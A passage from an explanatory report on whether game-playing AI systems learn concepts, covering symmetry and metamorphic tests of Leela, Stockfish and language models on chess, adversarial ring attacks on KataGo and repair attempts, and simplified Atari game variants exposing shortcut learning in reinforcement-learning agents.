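| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a score of 0.3 reflects uncertainty about the result, and a difference of 0.05 between two boards is small compared with that uncertainty. A difference of 0.5, which is a quarter of the whole scale, occurred on about 180 of the 200,000 artificial boards.

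### One failure in detail

In one position from a master-level game, with Black to move, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. When the researchers played the move and evaluated the new position, Black's chance had dropped to 0%. The rook move lets White checkmate.

To compare this with the table, the winning chances have to be turned back into scores. Leela's winning chance w depends on the score q and the chance of a draw d:

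w = ½(q + 1 − d), so q = 2w − 1 + d.

If Black wins 68% of the time, the chance of a draw, d, is between 0 and 32%, so Black's score before the move was between 0.36 and 0.68. After the move, Black's chance of winning, w, is 0 and Black's score is −1 + d, which is at most 0. Black's score therefore falls by at least 0.36, and by at least 1.36 if White is certain to win.

Unusually, this violation also shows where the error is. Black may have had a better move that justified the 68%, but the 68% was badly wrong as an estimate of what the recommended move would lead to. In the worst rotated and mirrored examples the researchers show, the engine's estimate of the winning chances of the player to move changed by up to 69 percentage points, and nothing on either board favours one estimate over the other.

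### More search, and a search for failures

More search makes Leela's evaluations more consistent, though slowly. Fluri and colleagues measured this on recommended moves. With a single node, which means using the network's first estimate and no search, 53.9% of evaluations changed by more than 0.05. This fell to 19.5% with 400 nodes and 6.5% with 3,200. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes takes eight times as much search and reduces failures by a factor of 3 at the 0.05 threshold and by a factor of up to 6.6 at higher thresholds.

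Search seems to help less with rotated boards. Going from 400 to 1,600 nodes cut the recommended-move failures above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.06%, but the board-transformation failures only from 0.6% to 0.4%. (The second of those figures comes from a smaller sample of 50,000 boards.)

Random sampling finds rare failures inefficiently, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random boards and measures how much Leela's score for each changes after a half turn. It keeps the boards with the largest changes, swaps pieces between pairs of them, and makes small random alterations, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square. It repeats this for up to 20 generations before starting again. Each run covered 50,000 boards, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes per board.

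| Method | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm (three runs) | 8.5–8.9% | 0.9–1.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.08–0.2% |

The paper's headline figure of up to nine times more failures compares 0.09% with 0.01% in the last column. The ratio is rough because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five boards. The genetic algorithm found fewer small failures than random sampling. The algorithm tested only half turns, which would explain at least some of the shortfall if the random sample went through all the symmetries, as in the main experiment.

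Breeding from boards on which Leela makes large errors can beat random sampling only if similar boards also tend to produce large errors. Since the genetic algorithm succeeded, some kinds of position must produce these errors much more often than others. The algorithm's rates don't measure how often a player would meet such positions.

### Why mirroring almost never fails

At the 0.05 threshold, board transformations fail about 50 times as often as position mirroring. Part of the gap arises because mirroring compares only two boards, while the board transformation check takes the largest difference within a group of eight, which contains 28 pairs. But even if every failing group had only one failing pair, the failure rate per pair would be 0.7%, compared with 0.4% for mirroring. Most failing groups probably have more than one, so the actual rate per pair is probably higher.

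The main reason is probably how Leela receives a position. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), the program always turns the board so that the player to move is on the same side. After mirroring, the pieces therefore reach the network as exactly the same numbers, so Leela didn't have to learn that White and Black are interchangeable. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), another study of Leela's network, lists a separate input for which colour is to move. That input still changes after mirroring, which may account for some of the remaining 0.4%.

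Nobody did the same for rotation. Leela's developers based its network largely on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that DeepMind's earlier Go programs trained on all eight rotations and reflections of every position, and picked one at random for each evaluation during play to average out any bias. AlphaZero dropped both practices because the rules of chess are not symmetric in general. A chess network built this way therefore has to learn from its own games that rotating a pawnless position doesn't change its value. Fluri and colleagues don't say how many pawnless positions were in Leela's training data, but if such positions are rare in master games, they are probably rare there too.

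Leela's developers knew about the problem. Release notes from April 2020, copied to a chess forum under the title *Lc0 soon to support chess960*, mention a new training data format meant to avoid giving the network different inputs for trivially equivalent positions. Judging by the 20.2%, either the network in the experiment didn't use that format or the format didn't cover rotated boards.

The two checks also differ in that the mirrored positions came from real games, while the rotated ones were random arrangements of pieces, which may be harder to evaluate. Results for another engine suggest that this doesn't fully explain Leela's results. Fluri and colleagues ran the same positions through Stockfish, and at the 0.05 threshold the order was reversed, with violations on 25.0% of mirrored positions and 7.5% of transformed boards. At 0.5, the transformed boards again had more violations. Stockfish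 gives extreme scores more readily than Leela, so the percentages for the two engines aren't comparable, but Stockfish's results clearly show that not every engine is consistent on mirrored master positions.

### Stockfish and the order of moves

Stockfish examines far more positions than Leela and uses much less computation on each. *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023) reports tests of Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions, using left-right mirrors, diagonal mirrors for boards without pawns, and swapped colours. It also reports a test unrelated to symmetry, which requires that replacing a rook or bishop with a queen not make its owner's position worse. Every test found violations, though the queen replacement test found few.

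Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the work and got almost the same numbers. With swapped colours, 31% of positions failed under a strict tolerance and 10% under a loose one. But they doubted that the result meant much, because Stockfish had searched only ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and many of the positions were random arrangements, endgames or checkmate puzzles. On 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, searched to 20 half-moves, left-right mirror failures averaged 3.4% across the tolerances and nearly vanished once the tolerance exceeded 30 centipawns. Real positions were essential to the improvement, since searching the original mixture to 15 or 20 half-moves made the results for swapped colours slightly worse.

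In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, the test result depended on how deep Stockfish searched. At a depth of 20 half-moves, it put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. With the colours swapped, it should have put Black ahead by the same amount, but it put Black ahead by 2.17. The two evaluations agreed within a moderate tolerance at depths 19, 21 and 23, disagreed at 22 and 24, and agreed at every depth from 25 to 30. A tester who stopped at depth 19 would have reported a pass, while one who stopped at 20 would have reported a serious fault. On a sample of 200 realistic positions, Martin and colleagues always found a depth beyond which the violations stopped.

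The researchers also found the main cause of these differences, which the original testers had only guessed at. Stockfish examines legal moves in a particular order, and mirroring the board changes that order. To save time, it spends less effort on moves that look unpromising, a judgment that depends partly on which moves it has already examined. Two equivalent boards can therefore get slightly different searches. To check this, the researchers modified Stockfish to list moves in matching order for a position and its mirror image. At a depth of 10, this eliminated more than 95% of the differences on random positions and about 65% on Lichess positions. At a depth of 20, it eliminated only 10% on random positions and 5% on Lichess positions, although about half of the differences became negligible.

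Martin and colleagues call the behaviour a feature, not a bug, because enforcing a symmetrical order would take computing time without making Stockfish play better. That is a good reason not to change the program, but at least one of the evaluations must still be wrong, since a player can't be ahead by 0.66 pawns on one board and by 2.17 on its mirror image. The explanation doesn't apply to Leela, whose recommended-move failures are most common when there is no search at all.

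However, search can make up for a poor evaluator. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish with its neural network and with an older evaluation formula written by hand, and gave the formula about 50 times as many nodes so that both versions played as well as Leela. Evaluations of the original and transformed boards then differed by more than 0.05 in 3.7% of cases with the formula and 7.5% with the network. When both versions used the same number of nodes, the formula's rate rose to 25.9%.

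### Does Leela have the idea of an equivalent position?

The results for Leela could mean either that it has not learned that a rotated board is the same problem, or that it has learned this but makes rare errors in applying it.

If a program recognised a rotated board as equivalent to one it could already evaluate, it would give both the same score, and even small differences would be rare. Mirroring produces a difference above 0.05 in only one position in 250, but the programmers had supplied that equivalence. Rotated and reflected boards show such a difference in one group in five, which is hard to explain as rare errors.

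On the other hand, 94% of those groups stay within 0.1. A program can achieve this without any notion of equivalence, by evaluating each board separately and fairly well. The recommended moves support this explanation, because they involve no symmetry and yet fail about as often at the 0.05 threshold (19.5%). Ordinary inaccuracy in evaluating positions could produce both failure rates.

Recognising who is winning is a different concept from recognising that two boards are the same problem. By the working definition, Leela has the first concept to a high degree, since its scores mostly track who is winning across rotations that the network had little chance to train on. The second concept is a relation between boards, not a feature of either one. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Leela has learned it for rotations, and Leela never needed to learn it for swapped colours.

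### Language models

Language models read a chess position as text, usually in FEN notation, which lists the pieces row by row from Black's side of the board. *Beyond Accuracy* includes a rotation test as well as the left-right mirror test mentioned earlier. The experimenters rotated 500 positions without pawns by 180 degrees and asked six models from late 2025 to evaluate both versions. They counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop. Even with this wide tolerance, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. DeepSeek Chat was consistent on 76% of left-right mirrored pairs but only 1.6% of rotated ones, and GPT-5.1 was consistent on 73% of mirrored pairs and 3% of rotated ones.

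The models' explanations suggest that they often misread the rotated board. The experimenters had told them to give no evaluation if a position was illegal. Together, the six models declined to evaluate 355 of the original positions and 1,367 of the rotated ones, although every rotated position was legal. In 818 of those replies, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. A half turn puts White's pieces where Black's usually stand, so the FEN text looks very different from that of a normal game. These failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understand that rotation preserves a position's value, because in many cases they were evaluating a different position.

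Models can sometimes handle unfamiliar text. When the experimenters rewrote FEN as a plain list of pieces and squares, GPT-5.1 gave consistent evaluations 97.4% of the time, though these were ordinary positions from the openings of real games. Current models may well do better, since stronger ones have replaced all six models tested, and five of those six answered without reasoning first.

The averages in this experiment are misleading because they leave out any pair in which a model declined to answer or announced a forced checkmate, a problem that could affect any test of this kind. GPT-5.1's evaluations of rotated pairs differed by 2,531 centipawns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 627, which makes GPT-5.1 look four times worse. But GPT-5.1's average covers 366 of the 500 pairs, and Claude's covers only 48. In another 274 pairs, Claude announced a forced checkmate on at least one of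 the boards, although Stockfish had found none on either.

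## Go programs: harmless extra stones and ring-shaped groups

Testers can rotate a chess position only if it has no pawns or castling rights, but the rules of Go treat every direction alike, so all eight rotations and reflections of a Go position are equivalent. Programmers have long built this symmetry into their Go programs, which makes rotation a poor test of what the programs have learned. Two research teams instead looked for changes that aren't symmetries of the board but should still make no difference to a position.

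### Groups, liberties and life

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group and take it off the board. At the end, each player scores roughly the points that their stones occupy or surround.

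A group is alive if its owner can prevent its capture however the opponent plays. Players usually ensure this by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties, so filling the first is illegal or futile, depending on the rules. A group is dead if its owner can't save it, even if its stones stay on the board for many more moves. Whether a group is alive depends on which points are next to which, and rotating the board doesn't change that.

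### Symmetry by averaging

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when both teams did their work. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how it uses the symmetries. At the start of each search, or when it plays without search, KataGo gives its neural network several rotated and reflected copies of the board, turns each answer back, and averages the answers. If p(s) is the network's list of move probabilities for position s, and S is a random selection from the eight symmetries, the averaged policy is

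p̄(s) = (1/|S|) · Σ g⁻¹·p(g·s), summed over every g in S.

When S contains all eight symmetries, p̄ is exactly equivariant, whatever the network has learned. Suppose someone first turns the board by a symmetry h. The terms of the sum become g⁻¹·p(g·h·s). Write k for g·h, so that g⁻¹ = h·k⁻¹. As g runs through all eight symmetries, so does k, and therefore

p̄(h·s) = (1/8) · Σ h·k⁻¹·p(k·s) = h·p̄(s).

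Even an untrained network would pass a rotation test if KataGo averaged the network's outputs this way. If KataGo averages fewer copies, chosen at random, the policy is equivariant only on average over those random choices.

### Adding stones that should not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested Go programs by taking positions from 99 recorded games and adding one stone, or one of each colour, deep inside an area that one player already controlled. A stone there is usually a wasted move, so the best move elsewhere should stay the same.

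No rule of Go identifies a pointless stone, so the researchers gave that job to a stronger engine, which they called the examiner. It was KataGo, the strongest program in the study, with 800 simulations per position. (A simulation, or visit, is one step of search, much like a node in the tests of Leela.) Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the player to move wins. The original position s and the altered position s′ count as equivalent if the same player is to move and

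|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.

If there are two extra stones, each one must also be worth no more than a pass, within the same tolerance.

The program fails the test if it picks a sound move in s but a move in s′ that lowers the winning chance by at least 0.5. To make such mistakes easy for people to recognise, the researchers also required that the original move still be good in s′ and that the new move also be bad in s. In a second version of the test, the program fails if its estimate of the winning chance, v, is about right for s but wrong by at least 0.5 for s′.

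Each game had about 600,000 altered positions, far too many to run the examiner on all of them. But if v(s′) is at least 0.5 away from V(s′), and V(s′) is at most 0.1 away from V(s), then v(s′) must be at least 0.4 away from V(s). The researchers could check this last condition without running the examiner on s′, and the check eliminated more than 99% of the candidates.

Without search, all four of the strong programs tested were easy to mislead. In 92% of games, the researchers found a position where adding up to two stones made KataGo choose a losing move. The rate was 96% or 97% for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. A game counts as a failure if even one altered position misleads the program. To mislead KataGo's choice of move, the researchers tried an average of about 128,000 positions per game, so a random pointless stone would hardly ever cause a blunder.

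The researchers then tested KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, had played against itself.

| Simulations per move | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Wrong about the winner, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives the rate of losing moves at 50 simulations as 58%, but the detailed results give it as 68% and list 58% as the rate of misjudging the winner. The difference is only two games out of 19. Fifty simulations is very little search for KataGo, and the drop in errors between 25 and 50 simulations suggests that more search would reduce them further.

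### The order of the moves

Go networks receive the recent moves as well as the current board, and the extra stones appeared as the last moves in the game record. In the main example, Black can capture a group of white stones. When the record ends with the two pointless stones, KataGo with 50 simulations instead rescues four black stones elsewhere. When the record ends with an ordinary White move, even the network without search finds the capture.

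Reordering the record should rarely change the best move, so it is itself a concept-preserving transformation, and the networks fail this test. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's answers over two orders of the same moves, the rate of losing moves without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The networks probably rely on a shortcut, playing near the opponent's last move, because in normal games that move often needs a nearby answer.

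Wang and colleagues object that the altered record is unrealistic because it implies that KataGo just chose a poor move. They add that an attacker who could force an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. Both points are fair when judging whether KataGo is safe from real opponents, but they matter less when judging what it has learned, since someone who understands the position can find the capture whatever the last move was.

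### Who checks the examiner?

The tests of rotated chess positions used the rules of chess to determine which positions were equivalent. This test of KataGo with less search instead uses KataGo with more search to determine equivalence, so an error that both versions share can hide failures. If a pointless stone causes both versions to misjudge the position, V(s′) changes, the pair no longer counts as equivalent, and the test discards it.

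Lan and colleagues foresaw this and gave the examiner a hint. They made it consider a\*, its own best move in the original position, and replaced V(s′) with

max(V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a\*)).

The second term is subtracted from 1 because it is the opponent's turn after a\*. The hint helps if the examiner missed a good move, but not if the examiner also misjudges the resulting position.

The examiner can also accept stones that matter. A player who is far ahead can lose ten points and still be almost certain to win, so a stone worth ten points might barely change V. In one of the researchers' examples, an extra stone helps White, but not enough to change who wins.

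To get a judgment that didn't depend on KataGo, the researchers showed 100 random examples to three amateur players. The amateurs quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. Given the program's original choice as a hint, they also recognised every losing move by a network without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search. For the other 30%, the only evidence that the move was a mistake comes from the examiner.

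The amateurs saw only pairs the examiner had accepted, so they couldn't notice failures it had wrongly discarded. The examiner would probably have discarded the best-known weakness of Go programs.

### Ring-shaped groups

Wang and colleagues found that weakness by training a program to beat one opponent, a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker played against it repeatedly and could query its network, but not see the network's internal numbers. An early version won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too soon. After the researchers blocked that trick, the attacker learned a different one, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

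In a typical game, the attacker plays badly and soon falls far behind. It leaves a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring, using moves that a person who had played for a few months might find. In these games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% most of the time, often until one move before the capture.

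| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also tested it on five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, each from the last point where it could still have won. With 1 billion visits per position, it chose a losing move every time.

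The attacker ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. It therefore does not beat KataGo by being better at Go.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which are low rates, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs. People can use the method more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several more programs this way. Since people could learn the method from game records, it probably doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of stones.

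### A one-stone difference

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone along a group. On a ring, the information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties repeatedly without detecting the repetition. It would therefore rate the ring as safe.

Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical boards, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in it. In one pair, from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone, which altered the score by at most one point. All the groups kept their liberties and remained alive or dead as before, and the best moves were the same. But many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently.

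An expert player, not an engine, chose the change, which does not affect whether the group is alive. An examiner that made KataGo's mistake would have estimated very different winning chances for the two positions and rejected the pair as not equivalent.

No rotation or reflection can turn one of these boards into the other, because symmetries preserve the number of black stones and recolouring a stone changes it. The two boards are therefore in different orbits. Averaging over the eight symmetries makes KataGo's answers consistent within each orbit, but it doesn't connect the answers in one orbit to those in another. If the network misjudges a ring in all eight orientations, the average is wrong too. Orientation doesn't seem to be the problem, since the published games include captured rings in the top left, top right and lower right of the board. KataGo could therefore pass every rotation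 test and still not have a general concept of a living group. (A later section gives the general form of this argument.)

The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. Each layer has 256 channels, each a map of the board that records some learned feature. Up to layer 25, the channels were fairly similar for the complete and broken rings. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo before and after training on ring positions. The difference between the two boards was fainter when the ring was alive, and it disappeared in a control pair where both rings were already broken.

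This is good evidence that something in the network responds to whether a ring is complete, but weaker evidence that these channels cause the mistake. The analysis covers only a few positions, and the researchers note that the retrained network begins to differ from the original in earlier layers, so the fault may start there.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions. He added contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties, which serve as matched controls. Within months, the original attacker almost never won, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

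*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The first defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, which might explain why it loses track of a large ring. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how each network performed against attackers trained specifically to beat it.

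| Network | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not stated | 78% |

All the attackers in the table captured rings. KataGo's developer added positions from the December attacker to the training data in February 2024, and by May that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another attacker, which made larger, longer rings and won 75% of its games. Similarly, in the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers when it used at least a little search, but the final attacker beat the final version by putting a smaller group inside the ring.

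The vision transformer was a fair test of whether convolution was to blame. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. The researchers built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning but White has a complete ring. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's winning chance at 79.9% on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate dropped to 1.7%, which is about right for both boards. With 2,048 visits, its estimate for the complete ring fell to 6.5%, so more search could correct the error in this small example. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may seldom meet such rings.

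The newest KataGo network the researchers tested dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger kind of network that month, which the researchers didn't test, so these win rates don't describe KataGo as it is now.

By the working definition, the tested networks have the concept of a living group to a high degree in ordinary games, where they evaluate positions better than any human. Training on rings extended this to similar rings, but much less to rings of other sizes or with different stones inside. A human player would treat all of these as the same problem and solve it by capturing the small group inside before the opponent closes in. The comparison favours humans in one respect, because nobody has trained an attacker on millions of moves against one particular person. But that can't explain the 11-by-11 example, where the researchers made the position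 by hand and a single stone changed the transformer's evaluation.

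## Atari agents on simplified versions of their own games

Exposing KataGo's trouble with rings took a specially trained attacker, but researchers exposed a similar gap in agents that play the Atari game Pong just by making the opponent stand still.

In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, each player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen and wins a point by getting the ball past the other. The game ends when one side has 21 points, and an agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score. One agent saw the screen, while another received a list of the objects on it and their positions. Both learned to win 21–0. The researchers then tested them against an opponent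 that stood still after each hit until the agent had returned the ball. The score of the agent that saw the screen fell to about −4, and the agent that received the list lost 21–0.

Returning the ball was no harder than before. Once the opponent has hit the ball, its paddle can't affect where the ball goes, so the agent has to reach the same place. The opponent's position does affect where the agent should aim, but an opponent that starts moving late should be easier to beat.

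*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the likely reason for the collapse. Its agents choose their moves with a decision tree people can read, and the tree for Pong relied on the height of the opponent's paddle. The researchers found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may even be the more reliable guide. Following the paddle is a shortcut, like recognising an 8 by its number of bright pixels, because in the original game an agent that keeps level with its opponent will usually be level with the ball too.

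### Editing the memory of a running game

The Arcade Learning Environment, the most widely used benchmark for Atari agents, comes without the games' source code, so testers can't simply rewrite a rule. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes numbers in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for instance, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black.

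Pong took more work. Two cells, 21 and 50, hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 50 achieves nothing, because the game overwrites it at the next step, but changing cell 21 does move the paddle. To produce the lazy opponent, the software does the following at every step:

1. It compares the ball's position with the previous one to find out which way the ball is moving.
2. If the ball is moving towards the agent, it puts the opponent's paddle back at the height where it last touched the ball.
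3. If the ball is moving towards the opponent, it changes nothing, and the opponent plays normally.

### What the heat maps missed

A common way to check what an agent has learned is to draw an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence its decisions but doesn't show how the agent uses them. For Pong agents, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. An agent that watches the ball to return it and the opponent's paddle to aim past it could produce much the same map as one that uses the opponent's paddle to guess the ball's height. To distinguish the two agents, a tester has to move the opponent's paddle independently of the ball, which seldom happens in the original game.

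A map can still be useful alongside a test of behaviour. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two in Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. The experimenters track what agents attend to during training, and at regular intervals they recolour the bricks or the score display and measure how much the agents' scores change.

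People had altered Atari games before. In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested a standard agent on changed versions of Breakout as part of their work on Schema Networks. The agent did badly even when they only moved the paddle a little closer to the bricks. The following year, a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released Toybox, which rebuilt a few Atari games so that testers could change them freely.

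### Why make a game easier?

When testers make a game harder and an agent's score drops, they have learned little, since a player who understood the game perfectly might do worse too. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore mostly used variations that should be no harder for people. If people do at least as well on the new version as on the original, difficulty can't explain an agent's drop. In the terms of metamorphic testing, the relation is an inequality: the score on the simplified game should be at least as high as the score on the original. (Testers of learned controllers use a similar idea, relaxed states, which the next section covers.)

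Three of the variations show how different these changes can be:

- In Freeway, the player takes a chicken across a busy road. One variation stops all the cars, so that it can cross safely. An agent that has learned to wait for a car to pass could wait for ever.
- In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her and coconuts fall. One variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts.
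- In Space Invaders, shields stop missiles from both sides. One variation shifts the shields, which leaves the task much as it was instead of making it easier.

HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games and had more than 224 variations of over 33 games by the 2025 study. The team found that standard agents systematically scored lower on simplified games.

A score of 500 is good in some Atari games and terrible in others, so the team measured performance change relative to a player that presses buttons at random:

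PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

Here S is the agent's score, R is the random player's score, and the subscripts indicate the modified and original games. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent does no better than random play on the modified game. In Freeway, random play scores 0, so an agent that falls from 31.4 crossings to 20.4 has a performance change of (20.4 − 31.4)/31.4, or −0.35.

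### Testing, retraining and comparing with people

Delfosse and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller study, but they also trained agents on the altered games, which helps explain the failures. They used PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The agent scores below are averages over three training runs, and the human scores are averages over at least three people.

| Change to the game | Agents, original | Same agents, altered | Agents trained on altered version | People, original | People, altered |
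|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
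| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The agents did worse on every altered game, while people did better on all of them except Boxing. Human scores are needed to show when an alteration makes a game harder, as losing an arm does in Boxing. People did about as badly as random play there (−10.8), so the agents' drop on that game isn't evidence of a shortcut.

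In most rows, agents that trained on the altered version did roughly as well as the original agents had done on the original game, or better. The same network and algorithm can therefore learn to win Pong with a lazy opponent. The original agents had learned something that didn't carry over to the altered version.

Kangaroo is different, because agents trained without the danger also scored 0, as did agents trained on Donkey Kong without barrels. Agents can earn points in Kangaroo by punching monkeys on the first floor, so they get rewards long before they learn to climb to the joey. Without monkeys, those early points disappear and the agents never find the later ones. Removing the danger makes the game easier for someone who knows the aim is to reach the joey, but it takes away the only thing these agents had learned to do. The result is good evidence that they didn't have the goal a person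 would have, but little evidence about whether they understood ladders.

The Freeway row with cars of one colour is the purest test in the table, because colour has no effect on the traffic. The change preserves the concept, just as shifting a photograph by one pixel does. The agents lost about a fifth of their score. People scored a third higher, although black cars are no easier to dodge. Practice or chance probably explains that gain, and may explain part of the other human gains too.

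### Does it help to give the agent objects?

In Pong, an agent that received a list of objects learned worse concepts than one that had to interpret pixels, though one might expect the reverse. In a list, the height of the opponent's paddle is just another number, as easy to use as the height of the ball.

Blüml and colleagues had more success with masks, which keep the input as an image but black out everything except the objects. One type of mask preserves the objects' appearance, while others reduce them to plain boxes or sort them into classes. All the masked agents learned to win 21–0, and they scored between 8 and 20 against the lazy opponent. The researchers suggest that a convolutional network's focus on neighbouring points leads the agent to use the ball, which bounces off the agent's own paddle. The masked agents' results also count against the earlier claim that fixing the Pong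 shortcut requires turning the screen into symbols.

The researchers also made the opponent invisible. The masked agents still won 21–0, while the object-list agent lost almost every point. It is interesting that the lazy opponent gave most of the masked agents more trouble than the invisible one. An agent that completely ignored the opponent's paddle should cope with both, so some of the masked agents probably still use it when they can see it. (A lazy opponent may also hit the ball from unusual positions, which could explain some of the difference.)

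Masking can lead agents to learn other shortcuts. In River Raid, the player flies along a river, which the masks remove from the screen. Masked agents still scored around 8,000, slightly more than the agent that saw the full screen. When the researchers straightened the river, the masked agents' scores fell below 3,000, while the full-screen agent's fell only to about 6,700. Since the masked agents couldn't see the banks, they had presumably learned the river's usual course from experience or from the objects along it.

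A newer approach changes how the list describes positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, give each object's position relative to the player. If p is an object's position, q is the player's, and the whole scene moves by b, then

(p + b) − (q + b) = p − q,

so the agent receives exactly the same input as before. They trained agents with each kind of input and tested them on ten HackAtari variations, one for each of ten games. They also tested them on shifted screens.

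| Input | Network | Loss on HackAtari variations | Loss on shifted screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional | 7% | 88% |
| Objects, screen positions | Simple layers | 62% | 44% |
| Objects, screen positions | Transformer | 30% | 50% |
| Objects, relative positions | Simple layers | 7% | 5% |
| Objects, relative positions | Transformer | 4% | about 1% |

We can't tell from the last column what the relative-position agents have learned, because the subtraction guarantees that they pass, just as averaging over rotated boards guarantees that KataGo passes a rotation test. The HackAtari column is better evidence because its variations do more than shift the screen. They include hiding the opponent in Pong and stopping the cars in Freeway.

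The pixel agent, surprisingly, lost only 7% on the same variations. Such results depend heavily on which variations are chosen and how the scores are averaged. Derstroff and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarter of the results. An agent could fail completely in two games out of ten, and the only effect on the mean would be to change which of the other results count. This makes it a poor choice for finding missing concepts, because the tester is looking for those failures, though it is a sensible way to compare learning algorithms, where one freak score shouldn't decide the outcome.

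### How far does the human comparison go?

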